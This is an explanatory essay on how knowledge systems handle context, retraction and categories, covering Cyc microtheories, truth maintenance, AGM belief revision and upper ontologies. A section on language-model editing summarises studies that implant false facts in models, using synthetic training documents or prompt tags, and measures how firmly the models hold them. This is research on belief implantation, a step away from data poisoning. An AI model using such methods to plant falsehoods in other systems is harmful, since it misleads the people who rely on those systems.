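Suppose a knowledge base has one microtheory for Newton's mechanics and one for Einstein's relativity. The Newtonian one includes the law of gravitation and the assertion that clocks run at the same rate however fast they move. The relativity one includes the assertion that a clock moving at speed v runs slow by a fraction of about v²/(2c²), where c is the speed of light. A user asks how much time a GPS satellite's clock loses each day because of its motion.

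1. In the Newtonian microtheory, the engine calculates from the law of gravitation that the satellite travels at about 3.9 kilometres a second.
2. A lifting rule allows the engine to carry Newtonian speeds into the relativistic microtheory, as approximations, if they are below 1% of the speed of light. This one is about 0.001%.
3. There, the engine puts the speed into the formula and finds that the clock loses about seven millionths of a second a day. (Gravity has a larger effect in the opposite direction, but the user didn't ask about it.)

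The Newtonian assertion about clocks stays in the Newtonian microtheory. If an engineer had let the relativistic microtheory inherit everything from the Newtonian one, the engine could have derived both that the clock loses seven millionths of a second and that it loses nothing. Keeping the theories apart prevents the contradiction only until answering a question requires both. The answer then depends on the lifting rule, which somebody who understands both theories has to write.

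Combining databases causes the same trouble. McCarthy imagines the Air Force and General Electric listing prices for the same jet engines under different assumptions about spare parts. For example, one might list an engine at $5 million with spares and the other at $4 million without. Both prices are correct, but a program that merges the lists will find two prices for one engine unless a lifting rule adds or subtracts the cost of the spares.

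### Shorter assertions and faster searches

Microtheories also made individual assertions shorter. Lenat lists more than 20 unstated assumptions behind the rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", such as that the person has a free hand, the wind is below hurricane strength, and the rain isn't ammonia, as he imagines it on Venus. An engineer can attach such assumptions to a microtheory once instead of repeating them in every rule. Similar assertions are likely to be in the same microtheory, where the engineer can copy and edit them.

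The inference engine can search the most relevant microtheory first. *Representing Multiple Theories* (Nayak, 1994) gives a mathematical reason to expect that dividing statements into contexts will reduce computation. For statements of a certain restricted form, the time needed to check whether a set is consistent grows only polynomially with the number of contexts. But the task remains NP-hard in the size of the largest context's vocabulary, so several small vocabularies are better than one large one. Forty true-or-false statements in a single context have about 1.1 trillion combinations of truth values. If the statements fall into four unconnected contexts of ten, a program can check each context separately, for a total of 4,096 combinations. Real contexts exchange statements, so the reduction is probably smaller.

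Lenat credits contexts with making a knowledge base of Cyc's size possible. He bases this on his team's experience rather than a timed comparison, and he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But he also reports that the contexts of 1989 proved inadequate, and he is unusually frank about why.

### Finding the right context

Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and thousands by 1998. Engineers had to place each new assertion in a context, and Lenat admits that choosing one could take longer than thinking up the assertion. If they chose badly, Cyc gave wrong answers or failed to use knowledge it had, and somebody had to find the misplaced assertion. If they didn't bother to choose, they ended up with a few enormous microtheories, such as the one for human activities. Questions needed a context too, since one like "Who is president of the USA?" has dozens of answers, depending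 on the date.

Lifting took so much computing that the builders allowed only its simplest cases. Cyc could therefore miss a conclusion even when it held every fact needed to reach it, because those facts were in different microtheories. For example, one microtheory might contain the rule that chlorine gas damages the lungs, and another the fact that mixing two cleaning products releases chlorine. A user who asks about housework in a third microtheory gets no warning unless Cyc can import both statements into it.

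This restriction also discouraged engineers from writing down a microtheory's assumptions. Lenat reports that the work was painstaking and brought little short-term benefit, so they did very little of it. The scheme needed those records, because an engine can't rewrite a statement for a new context if nobody has recorded what the old context assumed.

Even recorded assumptions could cause problems, because not every rule in a microtheory relies on all of them. If a microtheory about rainy days assumes that people have arms to carry umbrellas and feet to wipe on doormats, Cyc can't apply its umbrella advice to someone who has lost a foot. Lenat preferred to record the missing foot as an exception to the doormat rule only, but engineers then had to write exceptions rule by rule again.

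Large microtheories made searches slow, while small ones required constant lifting. Lenat suggested that the best number of microtheories was roughly the square root of the number of assertions. For a million assertions, that means about 1,000 microtheories of 1,000 assertions each.

He also proposed describing a context by its position on 12 scales, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. Engineers could start from the settings of a similar assertion and adjust a few, instead of searching a long list of named microtheories. Cyc could guess other settings. For instance, an assertion that mentions a car is probably about a time after the invention of cars. This seems a sensible way to divide up a hard decision, but even ten positions on each scale would give a trillion possible contexts.

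### Who said it and what it assumes

A scientist AI handles contradictory sources more simply than Cyc. If one chemist reports that a compound is toxic and another reports that it isn't, contextualization records two communication acts. Both records can be true, so there is no logical explosion, and nobody has to choose a microtheory. The Predictor then estimates a single probability that the compound is toxic.

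Contradictions remain dangerous among statements that the system treats as facts. Suppose the pipeline records both "this sample melted at 80 °C" and "this sample did not melt at 80 °C" as direct observations of the same test. Every theory gives that pair zero probability, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A trained network would still return a number, but no correct posterior would exist to compare it with.

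Contextualization resembles only some of Cyc's labels. Lenat's 12 scales include one for where information came from, one for who believes it, and a separate one for level of detail, which covers what sizes of objects matter and whether effects such as friction or relativity matter. For example, Cyc's microtheory of American geography includes the statement that the mainland United States is one continuous piece of land. This is true if the smallest things considered are about the size of a state, but false if the map includes Catalina Island, off California, which Cyc counts as part of the same territory. Recording which geographer made the statement doesn't resolve the conflict, because the same geographer could reasonably write that the mainland is continuous in one chapter and describe its islands in the next.

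Physics and chemistry have many such cases. Nayak's example is the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan, which scientists can model with either ideal or non-ideal gases. The ideal-gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, while the van der Waals equation allows for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, they give these pressures:

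| Volume | Ideal-gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 atmospheres | 0.981 atmospheres |
| 1 litre | 24.6 atmospheres | 22.1 atmospheres |

The answers differ by only 0.4% in the larger volume, so the simpler law is the sensible choice there for most purposes, but they differ by about 11% in the smaller one. Source labels could show which textbook used which law, but an engineer could not learn from them when to use each law, and the same author might use both.

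Asking the Predictor which law is true wouldn't help much either. Real gases follow neither law exactly, so it should give both a probability near zero. Nayak designed the logic to let a context contain statements that aren't strictly true, because many useful theories are approximations. A posterior over what is true can handle such a theory only if it is restated, for example as "the ideal-gas law is accurate to within 1% for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere". That statement can be true, and it includes the assumption that a microtheory would have kept in its label.

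Averaging over theories cannot replace these conditions. If the system gave the two laws equal weight, it would predict 23.4 atmospheres in the one-litre container, which neither law predicts. Averaging makes sense when one of several rival theories may be right, but scientists already know that both laws are approximations and roughly where each one works.

A defender of the single posterior could reply that a correct theory of molecules would explain both laws, including where each breaks down and why textbooks still use it. This is right in principle, and it is an advantage over keeping the laws in separate microtheories without explaining how they are related. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that calculating the properties of molecules exactly from physical laws is intractable, so approximations are needed, such as large neural networks or simulations that take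 a lot of computation. The Predictor would therefore have to learn some approximations of its own and the conditions under which they work.

Users could put assumptions into the context that accompanies a question, but would have to word them carefully. "The gas is at low pressure" is a normal condition, but "Carbon dioxide is an ideal gas" is false, and if the posterior gives it a probability of exactly zero, any probability conditional on it is undefined. The 2025 design calls for guardrails against inconsistent conditions because questions that include them have no unique correct answer. Asking what pressure the ideal-gas law gives would be safer, since that question has a definite answer even though the law is only approximate.

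The training data would often lack these conditions, because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. Lenat and Marcus warn that language models may confuse contexts for this reason. A Predictor might still learn the conditions from how people use each law, as with the unstated liquid in the chemists' law about precipitates. For example, it might learn them if writers apply the ideal-gas law to balloons but not to high-pressure cylinders.

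## How should one changed belief alter the rest?

Microtheories let conflicting statements stay in one knowledge base, but a statement that turns out to be wrong sometimes has to be removed. Suppose a laboratory reports lead in a village well, and a program draws twenty conclusions from the report, including that the pipes need replacing and that the water is unsafe to drink. The laboratory then retracts the result because the sample bottle was dirty. If an engineer deletes only the report, all twenty conclusions remain. Deleting all twenty could remove some that are still true, because the water may be unsafe for another reason. Engineers who edited XCON's rules had a similar difficulty because they had no full record of what depended on each rule.

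### Keeping the reasons

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program that keeps such records, called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside an inference engine, which sends it each new conclusion and the reason for it, called a justification. The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a node, without interpreting what it means, and labels the node "in" if the program currently believes the statement and "out" if not. A statement that is out is not necessarily false. If the program has no information about lead in the well, "the well contains lead" and "the well contains no lead" are both out.

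A justification, as de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, has two lists of nodes. It is valid when every node on the first list is in and every node on the second is out. The second list lets the system handle default rules, which apply unless something blocks them. Here is a small version of the well example:

| Node | Justification | Before the retraction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
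| 1. The laboratory has retracted its result | None at first | Out | In |
| 2. The well contains lead | Valid while node 1 is out | In | Out |
| 3. The well contains harmful bacteria | A separate test, always valid | In | In |
| 4. The water is unsafe to drink | One valid while node 2 is in, another while node 3 is in | In | In |
| 5. The pipes need replacing | Valid while node 2 is in | In | Out |

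When the retraction arrives, the system relabels the nodes:

1. Node 1 receives a justification and goes in.
2. The system finds every node whose current support depends on node 1 being out, directly or through other nodes. These are nodes 2, 4 and 5, assuming node 4 was relying on the lead. It clears their labels.
3. Node 2's only justification has failed, so node 2 goes out, and node 5 goes out with it.
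4. Node 4 has lost one justification, but the one from the bacteria still holds, so it goes back in.

The old justifications stay in the store, so if the laboratory later withdraws its retraction, the system can restore nodes 2 and 5 without having the engine derive them again.

Clearing the labels first stops beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the program also had rules that treat lead in the water as evidence of corroded pipes, and corroded pipes as evidence of lead in the water. If the labels weren't cleared, each belief could keep justifying the other after the retraction. Doyle's system accepts a belief only if its chain of reasons starts outside the circle.

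If two incompatible nodes are both labelled "in", the system traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and drops one of those assumptions. De Kleer found this clumsy. The system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so a program can't compare rival explanations side by side. Removing one contradiction often produces others, and a node may switch between "in" and "out" many times before the labels settle. When justifications can require nodes to be "out", deciding whether an acceptable labelling exists is NP-complete.

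### Storing every set of assumptions

Johan de Kleer worked at Xerox on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts what a measurement should show. If the measurement differs, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, and the program has to consider all of those assumptions together. De Kleer's system therefore labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it follows from. It keeps a separate list of "nogoods", the sets that lead to a contradiction.

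One of his examples has five assumptions, A to E. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or under {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or under {D, E}. Together the equations imply that y = 0, so the system combines each set for the first with each set for the second:

{A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D}, {B, C, D, E}

The program drops {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the known nogood {A, B, E}. That leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} in the label. If the program stops assuming A, it can read from the label that y = 0 still follows from B, C, D and E.

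Contradictory conclusions can coexist in this system, much as in separate microtheories. In the well example, an engineer would add the assumption that the laboratory's result is sound. When the result is retracted, the system records that assumption as a nogood and removes every set of assumptions containing it. De Kleer recommends this method because deleting a justification can require withdrawing old nogoods, which may affect every label in the store.

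A label can contain an enormous number of assumption sets. Five assumptions have 32 possible subsets, and a thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. De Kleer considered his system practical even with a thousand assumptions, because few real problems require examining more than a tiny fraction of the subsets. But combining sets multiplies their number. If a conclusion needs 20 premises and each premise has two alternative assumptions behind it, the label needs 2²⁰ sets, more than a million, and none is redundant.

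DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, call this label explosion. Their version leaves out sets that it can recover from others, and does the extra work when somebody asks a question. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* instead uses a cost function to decide which sets to explore. The number explored then grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even on problems whose full labels provably grow exponentially. The program gains speed but can't list every set in such a label. Engineers also had trouble connecting these systems to working programs. Paulokat's 1992 workshop report, *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, contrasts the large body of theory with the many problems that arose in practice.

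### Which belief should go?

A truth maintenance system can find the assumptions behind a contradiction, but it needs some other guide to choose which to give up. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave a general account of such choices in *On the logic of theory change*. It is now called the AGM model, after their initials. Two of them had previously studied how legal codes change, where removing one provision raises the same question of what else must go.

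The model represents beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out its three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. It amounts to contracting by the sentence's negation and then expanding.

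The main postulates for revision require that the new sentence be among the resulting beliefs, and that those beliefs be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence is consistent with the existing beliefs, the program should add it and keep all of them. Logically equivalent sentences must have the same effect. The requirement to accept the new sentence is the most disputed, because a sensible person sometimes rejects new information.

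These rules still leave a choice. Suppose a program believes that a meter reads high, that the meter works, and that a working meter reads high only if the water contains lead. It then learns that the water contains no lead. Dropping any one of the three old beliefs restores consistency, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop.

The AGM model therefore adds a selection function. The function selects the best of the largest subsets of the old beliefs that don't imply the unwanted sentence, and the program keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Always selecting a single subset works badly, because a revision that overturns an old belief then leaves the program with an answer to every question it can express. Always selecting all of them also works badly, because such a revision then leaves only the new belief and its consequences.

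Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a law of nature outranks a single fact. In the example, this ranking protects the rule about working meters but doesn't determine whether the meter was misread or is broken, so an engineer has to supply the rest of the ranking. Hanks and McDermott had argued against ordered defaults that the ordering was the real theory, and their objection applies here too.

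Revision is also hard to compute. In 1992 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed that, for most of the methods they examined, deciding whether a statement follows from the revised beliefs is among the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems in Σ₂ᵖ with their yes and no answers swapped, so revision is about as hard as default reasoning.

### Do the reasons have to be stored?

Doyle's system dropped "the pipes need replacing" because the only reason for it was gone. The AGM model doesn't attach reasons to sentences, so its postulates allow a program to keep the sentence about the pipes, which is consistent with everything that remains. Philosophers call Doyle's approach a foundations theory, in which each belief needs a reason, and the AGM approach a coherence theory, in which beliefs only need to fit together and should change as little as possible.

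The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who defended the coherence theory, argued that people rarely keep track of why they believe things and would clutter their minds if they tried. De Kleer's labels show that keeping track can create clutter for machines too. In the well example, however, the foundations theory gives the better answer, because a test result caused by a dirty bottle doesn't justify digging up the pipes.

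A belief base is a finite list of the statements somebody entered, from which the program derives everything else. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of both traditions, stresses that the choice between belief bases and logically closed belief sets matters for anyone building such a system. With a base, removing a statement also removes any conclusion the program derived only from it.

The choice also affects recovery, the most disputed AGM postulate. Recovery requires that a program that removes a sentence and then adds it back regain all its original beliefs. That seems right for someone who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in her pocket. But suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had a child. If a reliable source then tells you that she did have one, recovery would restore your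 beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was their only source.

The belief in a son returns because the original beliefs implied "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Recovery requires the program to keep that sentence when it removes the belief that she had a child, so relearning that she had a child also restores the son. Belief bases need not satisfy recovery. For logically closed sets, one alternative drops the postulate, but then two unrelated beliefs can't each survive the other's removal. If a scholar can give up the belief that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she can't give up the belief about Shakespeare and still believe that her car is outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible alternative for closed sets as an open issue.

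### Conditioning on the evidence

A Bayesian program doesn't have to remove beliefs. It conditions on new evidence, which means that it replaces each probability with the probability given that evidence. Let the well contain lead with probability 0.2 before any test, and let 95% of tests be sound. A sound test reports lead exactly when there is lead, and an unsound one reports it half the time regardless. The chance of a report is then 0.975 with lead and 0.025 without, so after the report

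P(lead | report) = (0.2 × 0.975) / (0.2 × 0.975 + 0.8 × 0.025) ≈ 0.91.

The retraction shows that the test was unsound. An unsound test is equally likely to report lead whether or not it is present, so the probability of lead returns to 0.2. Suppose also that the pipes need replacing with probability 0.9 if there is lead and 0.1 if not. Bacteria are present with probability 0.95, independently of the lead, and either lead or bacteria makes the water unsafe.

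| Statement | Before the report | After the report | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well contains lead | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| The pipes need replacing | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| The water is unsafe to drink | 0.96 | above 0.99 | 0.96 |

The results agree with Doyle's labels but come in degrees. Conditioning also determines which belief to doubt when there is a contradiction. In the meter example, if broken meters are more common than misread ones, the program will usually assign a higher probability to a broken meter. Conditioning handles the Cleopatra example too, because learning that she had a child raises the probability that she had a son without making it certain.

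All this requires a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of truth values. For the laboratory's result and its twenty conclusions, that means 2,097,151 independent numbers, unless somebody knows which statements don't affect each other. These numbers replace the AGM ranking, but like the ranking, they have to be supplied by someone or something.

The calculation could undo the report's effect because the program had recorded "the laboratory reported lead". If it had recorded "the well contains lead" as certain, every possibility without lead would have had probability zero. Conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, so it could never have lowered the probability of lead.

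The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. If a test raises the probability of lead to 0.9, the probability that the pipes need replacing becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The rule lets a program avoid becoming certain, but it can't reverse certainty, because a program that is already certain of lead has no defined probability for the pipes given no lead. It would have to go back to the prior and condition again on everything except the bad record. So even a Bayesian program has to store some of its reasons, or at least the original evidence, to be able to take evidence back.

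### What happens when people edit a language model

Researchers who change a fact in a language model want some related answers to change and others to stay the same. If a footballer moves to another club, the answer about his league may have to change, but the answer about his nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a tension between these two goals, since facts that should change together are hard to update as a group, and the edit can also alter facts that should stay the same. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) compared edited models with a Bayesian model that computed exact posteriors from the same data. The edits carried over poorly to related beliefs and left the models inconsistent.

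Some methods alter selected weights directly. Suppose an edit changes Ann's husband from Bob to Carl. A model should then also answer that Carl's wife is Ann, that Ann's husband was born wherever Carl was, and that the husband of Dora's mother is Carl, if Ann is Dora's mother. A benchmark called RippleEdits tests such consequences, and *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for 100 edits of facts about well-known subjects:

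| Method | Logical consequences, such as Carl's wife | Facts about the new object, such as Carl's birthplace | Facts that lead to the edited one, such as Dora's mother's husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 21% | 48% | 0% |
| SUIT | 26% | 50% | 0% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% when a question only changed the name used for the subject, so the failures came from reasoning with the new fact. The test was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but earlier results support the same conclusion. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older weight-editing methods scored below 50% on RippleEdits, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

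Training on many documents implants a belief more deeply than AlphaEdit or prompting does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They had another model write 40,000 documents consistent with each fact and trained Llama on them. They then set tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the false fact and defended it in debates. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, and models that had only read the fact in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged.

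Before generating the documents, Slocum and colleagues had to write several paragraphs about the world in which each fact was true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. As in the AGM model, the new fact doesn't determine which old beliefs to give up. The model trained on the inverse cube law was also inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

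Updates can also damage facts that should not change. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained four recent models on false facts such as "the capital of France is Lyon". They then repeated questions that the models had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away. Two facts are linked if they mention the same thing. In about 90% of the 139,000 pairs of facts they examined, the names had little resemblance to each other, yet roughly 35% of the answers for those pairs became wrong. Facts about frequently mentioned things were damaged most. The scoring accepted only known names for the right answer, so a few of these errors may be changes of wording, but that probably doesn't explain an error rate this high. Rehearsing a small set of popular facts during training reduced the damage.

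Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, found a possible reason for such incoherence. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score of the desired answer. Ideally, the direction that raises a fact's score would be opposite to the one that raises its negation's score, a similarity of −1. In the models they measured, the similarity was about +0.85, so a step that strengthened a fact would usually strengthen its negation too. They also proved that no network can correctly update both negations and chains of facts for every possible small step. The proof doesn't rule out success with carefully chosen steps, or with larger changes that its approximation doesn't cover.

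In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) avoided retraining a model for each new fact. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately, but it dropped the fact more easily when users pushed back.

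### Retracting a result in a scientist AI

The Predictor is trained to estimate a posterior given a dataset that stays fixed throughout a training run. Contextualization is good for handling retractions because it records both the report and the retraction as communication acts, and a dirty bottle can then be a hypothesis that explains both. An ideal Predictor would then reproduce the figures in the table for the well, and nobody would have to delete anything unless the pipeline had recorded the lead reading as a factual observation.

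When a retraction arrives between training runs, a user can include it in the context of a question. Sutradhar and Roger did something closer to this than to editing weights, and their results are mildly encouraging because their model often worked out consequences of facts it had never seen in training. A Predictor would also be trained specifically to make its answers depend on the context in the right way. Further training on the retraction alone would be riskier, since Zhang and colleagues found that even a narrow update spoiled many other answers. Retraining from scratch on the enlarged dataset avoids such a narrow update but takes far more compute.

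Because a real Predictor's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, the network may also update some conclusions and miss others. Bengio and colleagues want training to reduce such inconsistencies, and a program can test for some of them without being given the correct answers. Suppose the Predictor lowers the probability of lead to 0.2 but still gives the pipes a 0.9 chance of needing replacement if there is lead and a 0.1 chance if there isn't. The overall probability that the pipes need replacement must be 0.26. If the Predictor still gives 0.83, the program has found a conclusion that should have changed when the probability of lead fell.

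To run this test, the program needs a list of statements to ask about. A truth maintenance system could list all twenty conclusions that depended on the laboratory's result. The Predictor keeps no such list, so the Explainer or a person would have to suggest asking about the pipes.

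## Can designers agree on the basic categories of things?

To revise a belief or combine two sources, a program must determine whether two statements are about the same thing. Suppose an auction house's database lists an oak table at a certain address, made in 1950. A timber historian's database lists a piece of oak at the same address, from a tree felled in 1900. A program that treats these as one object finds two dates of origin for it. A program that treats them as two objects, each weighing 20 kilograms, may report that the room contains 40 kilograms of furniture and timber. To merge the databases safely, someone must first decide how a table is related to the wood it is made of.

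An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. An upper ontology covers only the most general kinds, such as object, process and quality, and is meant to serve every domain. People needed shared categories before the web existed, and in the 1970s an American standards committee proposed an architecture for integrating databases. John Sowa's *Building, Sharing, and Merging Ontologies* describes how the semantic web extended that task to everything online.

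Shared terms also have to be defined more strictly than English words. In Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* (1997), a transportation event requires the carrier and its load to travel together. A wagon of groceries rolling downhill qualifies, but a conveyor belt doesn't, because the belt as a whole stays where it is. Such precision requires a larger vocabulary, which Cycorp accepted because precise terms let people share knowledge in ways nobody had planned.

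### Four upper ontologies

Cycorp published the top of Cyc's ontology, about 3,000 terms, for others to use free of charge. Its builders designed it to organise common sense and made no strong philosophical claims for it. In *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, Forbus (2019) calls its categories "an engineering approximation to concepts".

SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, has about 1,000 terms. Ian Niles and Adam Pease of the software firm Teknowledge created it around 2001 by merging existing schemes, hoping it would become a standard.

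DOLCE, which a group based in Italy developed in the early 2000s, has a few dozen categories. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023) write in *DOLCE* that the system aims to make explicit the categories already present in language, thought and social practice. They expect some of these to change as science and social consensus change.

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which the philosopher Barry Smith and his collaborators developed for combining scientific data, has only 38 classes. Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021) write in *Basic Formal Ontology* that BFO describes reality itself, not language or concepts. They grant that current science may be wrong, in which case the ontology should be corrected.

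### One table or two things?

*Foundational ontologies in action* recounts a 2017 workshop in Bolzano that brought together designers of the main upper ontologies. The DOLCE and BFO teams later worked through the same set of cases. In one case, someone replaces a leg of a four-legged wooden table and later demolishes the table, but the wood remains.

Borgo and colleagues treat a table and its wood as two things in the same place. The wood "constitutes" the table at a time t, written K(wood, table, t). Under one axiom, if x constitutes y at t, then y doesn't constitute x at t. The table can't be identical to the wood, because it would then constitute itself, which the axiom rules out. After a leg is replaced, a different quantity of wood constitutes the same table. If the table is demolished, it ceases to exist but the wood remains.

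BFO has no relation meaning "made of", so Otte and colleagues describe a wooden table as a single thing, a portion of wood that has the function of a table. When a leg is replaced, the same portion of wood loses one part and gains another. After the table is demolished, the wood still exists but is no longer a table because it no longer has that function.

| Question | DOLCE version | BFO version |
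|---|---|---|
| Is the table the same thing as its wood? | No | Yes, while the wood functions as a table |
| Is it the same wood after the leg is replaced? | No | Yes, with a new part |
| Does the thing that was the table survive demolition? | No | Yes |

SUMO's answer is closer to DOLCE's. SUMO's *CorpuscularObject comparison table* lists artifacts among the objects whose parts differ from the whole, and nothing in that class can also be a substance. A wooden table therefore can't be wood, so an engineer connects the two with SUMO's *material* relation. An axiom in a 2001 version of SUMO adds that every part of a substance is the same substance. Read literally, this makes a carbon atom in the wood count as wood. Cyc avoids that result by giving each substance a smallest grain, which for wood is a plant cell.

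Cyc doesn't separate objects from substances as strictly as SUMO does. It classifies a snowflake as both a particle and a piece of solid water, so an engineer following that pattern could classify one thing as both a table and a piece of wood. Cyc also divides objects into time slices, such as "Albert Einstein while at Princeton", which it classifies as a person. By the same reasoning, a table during March and the same table during April are both tables, so a program that counts tables needs an instruction to ignore these slices.

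### Why the designers disagree

The argument that the wood and the table are two things relies on the logical principle that if two names refer to one thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true under the other. The wood existed in 1900 and the table didn't, so they must be different things. A defender of BFO can reply that a woman who teaches wasn't a teacher when she was born in 1970, yet nobody concludes that the woman and the teacher are two people. On this view, "the table didn't exist in 1900" means only that the wood wasn't yet a table.

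Both versions have trouble when parts change. If a carpenter replaced the other legs and then the top, one at a time, BFO's portion of wood could end up with none of its original wood. Borgo and colleagues avoid this by assuming, for simplicity, that a table remains the same as long as its top does. They also allow an engineer to treat "table" as a role that an object plays for a while. Two teams using DOLCE could therefore disagree about whether anything was destroyed.

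Another way to avoid putting two whole objects in one place is to give objects temporal parts. Theodore Sider's *Temporal parts* uses the example of a person's head, which is a spatial part of the person but also extends through time, with smaller temporal parts in childhood and larger ones later. The table and the wood could then share some temporal parts, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Cyc's time slices fit this picture. BFO and DOLCE treat objects as wholly present at every moment they exist, and allow temporal parts only for processes such as a tennis match. They add a time to the part-of relation instead, as in "this leg is part of the table at time t".

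The dispute over whether categories describe reality or thought has practical effects too. In another of the shared cases, Mr Potter resigns as the teacher of class 2C before the spring break, and Mrs Bumblebee takes over after it. Borgo and colleagues, using DOLCE, treat the post as a concept that applies to Potter, then to nobody, then to Bumblebee. The post still exists while it is vacant, so a program can advertise it. In BFO a role belongs to the person who has it, so Potter's role ends when he leaves, and Bumblebee gets a different one. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that BFO has no well-developed treatment of posts, and suggest adding them as a kind of information that can have several copies. DOLCE's approach seems more convenient for a school, but that isn't evidence that it describes reality better.

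*Toward a systematic conflict resolution framework for ontologies* lists further mismatches. BFO lacks DOLCE's categories for stuff, concepts and abstract entities, and DOLCE's basic categories don't include BFO's functions and boundaries. Experiments couldn't settle most of these differences, because both sides accept the same measurements of the table.

### Attempts at a standard

SUMO came out of the Standard Upper Ontology working group of the IEEE, an engineering association. According to the header of its source file, SUMO started from Sowa's ontology and merged in other work, including a theory of holes, a set of axioms about time, and "the relatively noncontroversial elements" of theories of parts and boundaries by Smith and Nicola Guarino. Smith went on to lead BFO, and Guarino co-authored DOLCE. The merge avoided some of their disagreements by leaving out the disputed parts, which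 is a sensible way to get a usable file but doesn't produce agreement. The working group faded out in 2003 without establishing a standard.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later attempted something less ambitious. The first part of their standard 21838 sets requirements for any top-level ontology, and further parts describe particular ontologies that meet them. The second part describes BFO, and the third, published in 2023, describes DOLCE. Engineers can therefore comply with the standard while using incompatible categories. Sowa (2014) wrote in *WordNet vs Ontology* that the history of universal ontology schemes spanned 2,300 years and was still continuing.

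Designers have agreed most in biomedicine. BFO is the top level of the OBO Foundry, a collection of ontologies for subjects such as infectious disease and plant development, and Otte and colleagues count more than 350 projects that use BFO. This is good evidence that a community can work with one set of categories for many years, but weaker evidence that those categories are the right ones, because a new project gains a lot from using the same categories as related projects.

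### Does a bad choice only cost space?

Lenat thought the dispute mattered little. In 2022 he recalled visiting Tokyo in 1986 and seeing the ontology of a Japanese project called Electronic Dictionary Research. Its top distinction was between things with souls and things without, and it put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second. The team knew that all trees have roots and need water and sunlight. They just had to enter each of these facts twice. Lenat concluded that a poor choice of categories makes a knowledge base longer but does no other harm.

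The number of rules a system needs depends on what its categories leave out. Lenat and Marcus explain how Cyc can conclude that a moose isn't a mouse. The 10,000 most common types of living things form about 50 million pairs, and without a suitable taxonomy engineers would need a separate rule for almost every pair. At Cyc's average price of $6.70 per assertion, those rules would cost $335 million, more than the whole project did. Cyc's engineers instead adopted the biologists' classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that generalisations of this kind reduced the work of building Cyc from a trillion person-hours to a few million.

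This doesn't refute Lenat, because the Japanese team could have added a category for all trees and entered each fact about them once. Categories can overlap, so a strange division at the top needn't prevent useful ones further down. His reply is persuasive for a single knowledge base. Maria Keet, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, reaches a similar view in *Foundational Ontologies*. She thinks that when people build an ontology of a particular subject, it probably doesn't matter much which upper ontology they use, as long as they use one and understand it. Her 2011 experiment, with 52 participants, suggested that the time people spent learning an upper ontology was worthwhile because it led to larger and more understandable ontologies.

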